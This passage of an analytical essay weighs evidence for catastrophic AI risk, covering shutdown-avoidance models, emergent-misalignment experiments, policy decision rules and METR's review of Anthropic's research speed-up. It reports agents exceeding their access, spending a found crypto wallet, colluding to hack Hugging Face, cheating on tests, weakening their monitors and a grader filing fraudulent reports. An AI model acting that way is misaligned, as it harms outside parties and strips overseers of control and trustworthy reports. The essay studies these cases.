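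The proof is valid, but it assumes an agent that plans perfectly, cares about distant outcomes, and values states of the world instead of conduct such as following instructions. It also counts every assignment of rewards equally, and developers do not hand out goals at random. Suppose training makes shutdown w times as likely to be the agent's favourite outcome as any one of the alternatives. The probability becomes

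P(avoids shutdown) = k/(k + w).

If training makes an agent 1,000 times as likely to choose shutdown as any one alternative, an agent with nine alternatives avoids shutdown less than 1 per cent of the time, but an agent with a million does so 99.9 per cent of the time. Whether an agent tends to avoid shutdown therefore depends on whether the effect of training outweighs the number of alternatives, and nobody can yet calculate this for a real network. Turner later argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that rewards shape a network's habits during training but need not become its goal.

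Capability matters as well as goals. Suppose that resisting shutdown succeeds with probability s, brings a gain G if it works and costs L if it fails. An agent that weighs these resists only if sG > (1 − s)L, or

s > L/(G + L).

If the agent would lose nine times as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, it complies until it has a 90 per cent chance of winning. Until then, it behaves like a harmless system, so people who accept the argument take little comfort from the obedience of weaker models, and the argument is hard to test.

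### Exploratory engineering without a theory of goals

In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed treating research on future AI systems as exploratory engineering. Their paper *Exploratory Engineering in AI* points out that engineers can test a system or prove theorems about its software only once it exists. It suggests studying the mathematical structure of whole classes of future agents. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, the version in *Communications of the ACM*, compares this approach with earlier work in physics, astronautics and computing.

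Some arguments that future AI systems will be dangerous draw on agents like AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but mathematicians can prove things about it. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied a similar agent that could tamper with its own inputs. They found that, under reasonable conditions, an agent built to maximise reward would feed itself the maximum reward and then act as if its only task were to survive.

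The comparison with Drexler holds for the mathematics but not for its application to real systems. Drexler's calculations rest on quantum mechanics and thermodynamics, which apply to a molecular bearing whoever makes it. A theorem about AIXI applies to a trained network only if the network is sufficiently like AIXI, and no agreed theory predicts what goals a network acquires in training, or whether it acquires any. Drexler limited exploratory engineers to questions that current science can answer, which excludes questions about the goals of trained networks.

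Drexler could also design around whatever he didn't understand, because he needed only one workable design to support his claim. A person forecasting danger cannot choose the design, since companies will build whatever sells or performs best. Exploratory engineering could therefore show that a dangerous AI system is possible, but not that the systems people build will be dangerous.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a superintelligence, an AI system better than people at almost every mental task, will kill everyone if anyone builds it using anything like present methods and understanding. This has the form of an impossibility argument, because they claim that no such system can be safe, whatever its details.

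Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow a network by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, without understanding what the numbers do. The system's goals may therefore be only loosely related to what its developers rewarded. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, yet people invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. A superintelligence with equally unexpected goals would probably have better uses for the Earth's resources than keeping people alive. They think the outcome is predictable even though the path is not, just as a spectator can predict that a chess program will beat an amateur without predicting its moves.

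The evolutionary analogy is good evidence that selection can produce unintended wants. It is weaker evidence that AI training always will, since evolution is a single case, in which no one could inspect the results or change the process. The chess analogy assumes that the AI system would be working against people, which is the point in dispute.

Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, made a more specific objection in a 2025 review, which was that the book's case depends on a sharp break between the systems that people can study and the one that kills them. If AI improves gradually, developers can learn from the failures of systems too weak to do much harm, and Collier found that the book does little to show why they couldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but cannot retrieve after launch.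 The comparison shows that the last step could differ from all the earlier ones, but it doesn't support near-certain failure, because engineers do land probes successfully.

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, dismisses Yudkowsky and Soares's book as consisting entirely of narrative. That is unfair, because the book's claims about training can be true or false regardless of the stories told alongside them. But the post does contain a good example of how little a story proves. In one of the book's parables, alchemists fail to make gold even though the king has threatened to kill them and their villages. The critic took the gold to stand for superintelligence, which companies were failing to build, while Yudkowsky and Soares meant it to stand for making superintelligence safe.

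### What a model learned from insecure code

Experiments can provide some of the evidence that the theory lacks, because they show what training does to real networks. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. It sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or said that it wanted to take over the world, although nothing of the kind appeared in the added training data. They called the effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is, roughly, one that acts in ways its developers did not authorise and would not have wanted.

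The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was about 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards for their interesting results, and 6 per cent on 48 questions that the team registered in advance.

Betley's team also trained models on comparison sets. A model trained on secure code showed no such effect, which ruled out extra training alone as the cause. In another set, the answers contained the same kinds of flaws, but the users had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. A model trained on this set also seemed normal, which suggested that the harm came from what the code implied about the assistant's intentions and not from the code itself. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect and also found it in models trained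 on bad advice about health, law, money and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026), by a team that included some of the original researchers, reported that the educational comparison was less reassuring than it had looked. It found that a newer model, GPT-4.1, trained on the educational set gave misaligned answers when the test questions contained cues from the training requests. The paper also tested common remedies, such as mixing the bad data with ordinary helpful answers. The table compares plain questions with questions that contained a cue, either a request to format the answer as a Python string or a mention of fishing.

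| Model and training data | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes (one question) | 0% | 8.7% |

A tester who asked only the plain questions would have concluded that the remedy worked. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not remove the problem either.

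Other results make the effect look less general. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models, only two showed it in both training runs and three more showed it in one. The models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early prevented the misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of the coding skill. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that a model's misbehaviour on a prompt depends strongly on how similar the prompt is to the bad training data, as measured by activity inside the network. If so, the misalignment weakens as prompts become less like that data and does not take over the whole model.

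The studies disagree about whether susceptibility to misalignment increases with model size. This matters most for systems that nobody has built, because researchers can't extend a trend to larger models until they agree on whether it exists. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and susceptibility, which accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation, with consistent effects only above 200 billion parameters. In November, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reported no clear relationship with size across eight open models and 13 training sets. It also found that a single misalignment rate depends on who or what judges the answers, the threshold the judge uses, and which questions the testers choose. Models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed, though deception increased fairly consistently.

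A result that researchers produced on purpose can be evidence about a machine that doesn't exist, because it can refute a general claim. Here, one model was enough to refute the claim that narrow training can have only narrow effects. The result also partly demonstrates the premise that developers cannot reliably choose a system's goals, because the training changed far more than the task required. Dubiński and colleagues add a reason to expect something similar in practice, since any bad examples that slip into a company's training data will be mixed with a lot of good data, as in their experiments.

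An experiment that deliberately makes training go wrong cannot show how often ordinary training does, just as a crash test doesn't show how often cars crash. Most of these experiments also recorded what a model wrote in reply to a question. A model can write that it wants to rule the world without keeping that aim across many tasks or planning for it. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that training can go wrong than that it produces a model that persistently works against people.

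### Nineteen incidents without a denominator

In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six reports. By 16 October the company had described 19 cases, none of which anyone had set out to produce. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them happened in May or June, and that OpenAI learned of three June cases only in August or September.

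In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had refused it access. In another, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports. These cases arose while the company was training or testing models, not while customers were using them.

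The most serious incident came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to agents looking for ways to cheat on a test of hacking skill. Agents that should have worked separately found a way to exchange messages and divide up the work. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Some agents refused to take part and wrote that the others were acting unethically. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

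The reports count nineteen incidents but don't give a rate. The rate would be one in about 53,000 if there were a million runs, or one in about 53 million if there were a billion. The count includes only incidents that OpenAI noticed and chose to disclose. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cites the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that companies face more pressure to disclose an incident that harms outsiders than one that stays inside their own systems.

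The incidents are also not all independent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic blamed three break-ins by its models on a configuration mistake by Irregular, a contractor, and that a social network company also blamed Irregular for letting the company's model reach the internet. Several incidents with one cause are weaker evidence of how often AI agents misbehave than the same number with separate causes.

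OpenAI's investigation is more informative about the conditions in which agents misbehave. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Later tests showed that the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its public product could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. A single figure for how often "AI agents" misbehave would hide differences of that size.

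METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a larger collection, has the same limits. It scores 44 cases for how far an agent exceeded its instructions and how much it hid. Twenty-five involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. But 18 came from METR's own tests, where its staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating. METR found no case in which an agent had effectively disabled its monitors. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) later described two cases in which agents weakened their monitors, and OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

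The data theft and unauthorised payment in these cases fell far short of catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's safety policy, calls harm severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The agents also did not have to overcome a prepared defence. OpenAI's staff had seen early signs in May without grasping their importance, and they began shutting the agents down in July, on the day an alert exposed the intrusion. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

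People also disagree about what caused the behaviour. Mowshowitz described the behaviour in an earlier set of OpenAI disclosures as early instrumental convergence, because the models got around restrictions to finish their tasks. The Hugging Face incident fits that description better, because some agents began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group instead of working on their own tasks. But ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the companies mostly blamed minor operational mistakes and impossible tasks. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks automated graders probably rewarded successful cheating during training. In the hospital case, a grader did mark some of the agent's answers correct.

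These explanations are compatible, but they imply different things for future systems. If the main cause was rewarded cheating, better grading should remove most of the behaviour. If the main cause was that access is useful for almost any hard task, the behaviour should persist under good grading and increase as models become better at planning. The incidents fit both explanations. They support the premise that an ordinary goal can lead an agent to seek access nobody gave it, but they provide little evidence that an AI system could defeat people who were ready for it. They also weigh against the strongest version of Yudkowsky and Soares's case, because they gave a warning while the systems were still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

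### Probabilities without past cases

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of extinction by AI. A forecaster can count past cases, derive the probability from a theory, or rely on judgement. Astronomers have both a record and a theory of asteroid impacts, but there are no past cases or theory of extinction by AI, and nobody can check whether a forecaster's judgement of such rare events is accurate.

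In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record on shorter-range questions, gave 0.38 per cent. If there were 100 independent risks of this kind, the chance that none of them happened would be about 5 per cent at 3 per cent each and about 68 per cent at 0.38 per cent each. A record of 100 such risks without a disaster would therefore favour the superforecasters by about 14 to 1, but no such record exists for a disaster that can happen only once.

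Breaking the claim into steps helps to locate the disagreement but doesn't remove it. In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave six premises probabilities, each conditional on the ones before, and multiplied them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

He later raised the total to more than 10 per cent. A more worried reader who entered 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.95 would get 30 per cent, and a less worried one who entered 0.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9 would get about 0.35 per cent. None of these entries looks absurd, but the totals differ by a factor of almost 90.

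Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure such as 3 per cent is a summary of opinion, not a measurement. But missing data does not make the risk low, and anyone who calls it negligible also needs evidence. Even without past cases, some estimates are better founded than others. Compton's committee judged that an atomic bomb would work before anyone had exploded one, although it had a good theory, which AI forecasters lack. AI forecasters can still build a track record by predicting earlier steps, such as how often next year's models will try to get around a restriction.

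### When quiet years count as evidence

Another objection is that the claim cannot be falsified. If a forecaster gives superintelligence a 2 per cent chance of arriving within ten years and it doesn't arrive, the forecaster can say that this was the likely outcome. The behaviour of present systems also cannot disprove a warning about systems more powerful than any yet built.

Sceptics' forecasts are also hard to test, because a single forecast of an unlikely event is hard to refute whichever side makes it. Ten years without the event would not refute a sceptic who gave it a 0.002 per cent chance. Nor can anyone confirm that no AI system will ever be dangerous, since a later system might be. People can test the premises behind these forecasts if they say in advance what they expect to see.

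The objection is strongest against anyone who counts AI systems' bad behaviour as proof that they are dangerous and good behaviour as proof that they are hiding it. Under probability theory, if seeing misbehaviour would raise an observer's estimate of the danger, not seeing it must lower that estimate. Suppose an observer gives a 20 per cent chance that current methods produce dangerous goals. She puts the probability of seeing serious misbehaviour next year at 90 per cent if they do and 60 per cent if they don't. Her estimate should rise to about 27 per cent if she sees it and fall to about 6 per cent if she doesn't.

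If no one has found dangerous behaviour in a system, how much that should reduce concern depends on how hard people looked and how well the system could hide it. Good behaviour in tests is less reassuring if a model can recognise them, because it may behave differently outside them. Tests can also miss problems for simpler reasons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that earlier tests had missed and that appeared when staff used a long-running model internally.

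### Speculation and its foundations

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* argues that speculative work should be given little weight until other researchers have examined and replicated it. By that standard, the claim that AI poses an existential risk is extraordinary and lacks evidence to match. Some commenters objected that the post offers no neutral test of what counts as evidence, and that benchmarks and trends are evidence, even if weak. The author conceded that work can be sound without formal peer review.

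The standard is too strict as a general rule. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum was speculative, unpublished and wrong about the critical mass, but it deserved attention because it rested on physics that others could check. In 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated from how carbon dioxide absorbs heat that adding more of the gas would warm the Earth, long before anyone could confirm this from temperature records. A speculative argument deserves more weight when its premises are better established. Arrhenius's argument therefore deserves more weight than the argument from idealised agents, because no comparable theory supports the latter's central premise about the goals of trained networks.

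The post is more convincing when it warns against using evidence for one claim as evidence for another. Evidence that a system can complete longer software tasks does not show that it has any goals, and evidence that an agent stole test answers does not show that it could overpower a government. Detailed scenarios can mislead in a related way, because each added event makes a story more vivid but less likely. Readers can then forget that the scenario is hypothetical, as Nordmann complained about nanotechnology.

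### Observations that would move an estimate

Advocates and critics could agree now on what would count for or against each premise:

| Premise | Would raise confidence in it | Would lower confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| Training can produce lasting unwanted goals | The same aim appears across unrelated tasks and survives retraining | Researchers correctly predict a new model's aims from its training, and find none of this kind |
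| Agents seek power because it is useful | Agents seek extra access even on solvable tasks, after training that never rewarded cheating | The behaviour disappears once developers fix their graders and impossible tasks |
| Developers cannot correct bad goals | Remedies keep hiding misbehaviour that a cue brings back, especially in larger models | Remedies hold while outside testers search hard for cues |
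| A system could defeat attempts to stop it | Agents evade a prepared team in realistic exercises | Monitors keep stopping agents early as the agents become more capable |

OpenAI has unintentionally begun to test the second row. After the incidents, it improved its grading, extended monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and testing, and blocked models from the live internet during both. Blocking internet access makes break-ins at other companies rarer whatever the models are trying to do, so a fall in break-ins would be little evidence about their goals. A better measure would be the number of attempts to get around a restriction per million runs, on tasks of similar difficulty and with equally sensitive monitors.

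## How much evidence is needed before acting on AI risk

The observations that would show whether AI systems seek power may take years to collect, and governments and companies have to choose rules in the meantime. They need a standard of evidence for action, which can differ from the standard for belief. A patient who thinks a lump is probably harmless can still have good reason to get a biopsy.

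### The cost of each error

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists must consider the consequences of being wrong when they decide whether a hypothesis has enough support. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one risks a mistake. Rudner compared testing whether a drug is free of a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with testing whether a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. A mistake about the drug could kill people, so a tester should demand much stronger evidence for it. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner also wondered how sure the physicists of the Manhattan Project had wanted to be that no uncontrollable chain reaction would spread, and why they had settled on that level.

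The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let other people weigh the consequences of error. But Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that these consequences matter earlier, while scientists are still producing the data. In one of her examples, pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat livers from a study of the pollutant dioxin showed tumours. Counting doubtful slides as tumours raises more false alarms, while not counting them misses more real tumours. AI researchers make a similar choice when they decide how bad an answer must be to count as misaligned.

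The costs of error affect how much evidence to ask for, not what the evidence shows.

### A rule for acting

Let p be the probability that a harm will occur if nobody acts, L the loss that a measure would then prevent, and c the cost of the measure. A simple rule is to act if

pL > c, or p > c/L.

Suppose that an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion and that a government is considering two measures. All the figures here are invented.

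| Measure | Cost | Loss prevented | Worth it if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and outside testing, easy to repeal | $1 billion | $100 billion | 1% |
| A ban on training more capable systems | $300 billion | $900 billion | 33% |

An official who puts the risk at 3 per cent should support the reports, which would prevent an expected loss of $3 billion, and oppose the ban, which would prevent an expected loss of $27 billion but cost $300 billion. An official who puts the risk at 30 per cent should reach the same two conclusions. Their tenfold disagreement would matter only if the level of risk at which one of the measures becomes worth its cost lay between their estimates. The MAUD Committee was in a similar position in 1941, when its most pessimistic estimate of the critical mass was almost five times its most likely one, but both supported going ahead.

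People can abuse the rule by choosing a large enough L. If L is the whole future of humanity, almost any p will justify almost any ban. One safeguard is to ask how much of the loss the proposed measure would prevent, since a ban in one country might only move the work to another. Another is to count disasters that the measure could cause or fail to prevent, for example by delaying a vaccine.

### What waiting is worth

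The rule treats the decision as now or never, but a government can often wait and learn more. Suppose p is 40 per cent, so that the ban passes the test, and suppose that a year of research would show for certain whether the disaster is coming. Banning now has an expected net benefit of

0.4 × 900 − 300 = $60 billion.

Waiting, and banning only if the research confirms the danger, gives

0.4 × (900 − 300) = $240 billion,

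because in the other 60 per cent of cases nobody pays for a ban. The government should wait.

This result assumes that no disaster happens before the research is finished. Let q be the chance that a disaster, if one is coming, arrives before the results. The value of waiting then falls to 240(1 − q) billion dollars, which is less than the value of banning now if q exceeds 75 per cent.

Years without an accident may be weaker evidence of safety than people assume. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch in 1986. A shuttle with a one in ten chance of disaster on every launch would survive nine launches about 39 per cent of the time.

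Waiting also has no value if nobody is doing the research, which strengthens the case for cheap measures that produce evidence. At a risk of 3 per cent, the ban would cost more than the losses it is expected to prevent, but knowing for certain whether the disaster was coming would be worth 0.03 × ($900 billion − $300 billion), or $18 billion. If incident reports had a one-in-ten chance of providing that knowledge in time, the information alone would be worth $1.8 billion, more than the reports cost.

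### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to the danger.

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have applied to AI models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Newsom wrote that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. He also objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Several members of Congress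 had written to him that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

Casper and colleagues think that demands for evidence before acting on AI risk can keep the evidence from ever appearing. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In food regulation, for example, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those make companies produce the missing information.

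SB 1047 both restricted the release of models and required audits and safety plans. The lack of evidence was a fair objection to the restriction, but a much weaker one to the audits and plans. Newsom's point about size is similarly weaker against a registration requirement. A model's cost is a poor guide to its danger, but if a government uses cost only to decide who must register, a mistake mainly causes some unnecessary paperwork.

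Companies also have reasons not to volunteer evidence. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. They also quote legal advice that warns companies not to write down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. They propose 15 process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

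The historical argument is less convincing. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies did call for more research to delay regulation, which shows that people can use demands for evidence as a tactic, but not that Newsom or anyone else in the AI debate was doing so. Tobacco and climate change are also cases where the warnings proved right, so they are no more representative than a list of experts' famous mistakes.

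Casper and colleagues also criticised a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policies involving a large commitment should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper's group pointed out that five of the 17 had business affiliations that the article did not disclose, and called its milestones for policymakers too vague to use. The affiliations are relevant but don't refute the argument. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group made more specific proposals, asking governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Researchers need that protection because measuring misuse often means bypassing a model's safeguards, which many developers' terms of service forbid. All of these proposals would produce evidence, so the two groups now recommend many of the same things.

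Arvind Narayanan belonged to that larger group, although he and Sayash Kapoor oppose costly policies based on speculative estimates of AI risk. They object partly because the data are missing, but in their 2024 essay they also argued that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They favour policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

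The argument from democracy gives a government good reason to publish its evidence before it restricts anyone. But a government that does nothing also exposes people to a risk, based on the controversial belief that the risk is small. Requiring a policy to be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible is also stricter than the rule pL > c, under which a policy is justified when the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost. The requirement would exclude a measure that costs $1 billion, prevents an expected loss of $3 billion and has no other benefit.

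Process rules are sometimes more burdensome than Casper and colleagues suggest. Fifteen sets of documents take skilled people time to prepare and may expose trade secrets, and companies can learn to fill in forms without giving a regulator any useful information. A low standard of evidence is justified for such a rule only if the information it produces could change someone's decision. Even good process rules do not settle the hardest question, which is whether to adopt an expensive measure against a harm that may occur before there is evidence for it.

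### Uncertainty without a single probability

The rule needs a value for p, and estimates vary widely. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 per cent and a group of worried experts put it at 25 per cent. Lohn thinks some of this gap arises because a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance.

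Suppose you are about to roll a six-sided die and have seen only three of its sides. One has a star and two are blank, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, the strength of the evidence for a claim, and the upper figure Plausibility, what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between them measures ignorance. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, your best estimate is 1/3.

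For AI risk, an expert would give three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. An expert who gives a probability of 25 per cent might mean either of these:

| C | N | I | C/(C + N) | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.25 | 0.1% | 99.7% |

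Under the rule for acting, an expert with no ignorance should support the incident reports, whose threshold was 1 per cent, and oppose the ban, whose threshold was 33 per cent. For an expert who is almost wholly ignorant, both thresholds lie between Belief and Plausibility, so the evidence doesn't settle whether to support either measure. That expert has much more reason than the first to pay for research.

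Combining the opinions of experts who disagree is harder. Suppose one expert, who is 80 per cent reliable, is sure that a catastrophe is coming, and another, who is 75 per cent reliable, is sure that it isn't. They cannot both be reliable, so the usual method, Dempster's rule, discards that case, which had a weight of 60 per cent. This leaves 20 per cent for the first expert alone being reliable, 15 per cent for the second alone and 5 per cent for neither. The rule scales these up to total 100 per cent, giving 50, 37.5 and 12.5. Only 12.5 per cent is counted as ignorance, although the experts contradict each other, so a minister who saw only the result might think the question was well understood. Lohn warns that when experts conflict, Belief and Plausibility are not always limits on the probability. The inputs are also still opinions, though more informative than a single number.

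The rule also needs an estimate of the loss. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues proposed that one group should write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters should then estimate the probability and cost of each. If underwriters gave a scenario a one-in-a-thousand chance per year and a loss of $50 billion, it would add $50 million a year to the expected loss. A safeguard that halved the risk for $10 million a year would be worth buying.

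Underwriters have experience with rare disasters, but their figures for AI would mostly be judgement, and their estimate of total losses would omit any disaster nobody had imagined. Still, listing each scenario with its estimated loss would let critics challenge a specific scenario or loss instead of arguing about a general sense of danger.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up

In November 2026, one of Anthropic's safety rules came to depend on judgement about the future. The rule is a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company describes as voluntary, and it covers AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company can meet the threshold if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. It must also be plausible that automating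 research explains a substantial part of the doubling.

METR spent 11 weeks investigating how fast Anthropic's models were improving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team studied internal test results, computing and staffing data, and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team judged that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the ranges around that figure.

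| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of a combined benchmark score | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Brinsa |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Brinsa |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times | Lorica |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them | Brinsa |

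METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that we should expect a figure of this size. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If computing power grows at its old rate, Anthropic's algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter about equally, the pace of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Because new ideas also get harder to find, Cotra roughly estimates that labour must become ten times as productive.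 The match with the poll is weak support, because both numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. METR (2026) had found, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

### Evidence behind black bars

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say where the redactions mattered. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

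A careful reader with only public data could conclude that AI progress has not lastingly accelerated. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of released models fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration is clearer when unreleased models are included, but outsiders cannot test those.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. In the public version of the risk report, released in August, Anthropic had said that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR chose its own methods but worked from Anthropic's records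 and interviews, and it did not ask to try the unreleased models. Its verdict is therefore stronger evidence than the company's word, but weaker than an independent measurement like that of the British physicists who brought their own laser to check the Soviet T-3 tokamak in 1969 and published their results.

### A threshold met by expectation

On 2 November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it said that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, since the first is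 about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark scores reveal a faster trend only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. In the terms used above, q is high, so waiting for proof is worth little.

Considering inductive risk leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that taking precautions too late would do ten times as much harm as taking them too early. The company should then start when the chance that the speed-up has passed the threshold of 2 exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. If its uncertainty about the speed-up follows a bell curve centred on 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.5, that chance is already about 42 per cent. With that much uncertainty, the chance would be far above 9 per cent whether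 the best estimate was 1.97 or 2.03, so the difference hardly matters.

Outsiders can check the wording of the policy, the dates of the filings and the scores of released models, but not the forecast. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when. METR saw some forecasts for a future model but could not publish them. Without a number and a date, no later result could show the public that the determination was mistaken.

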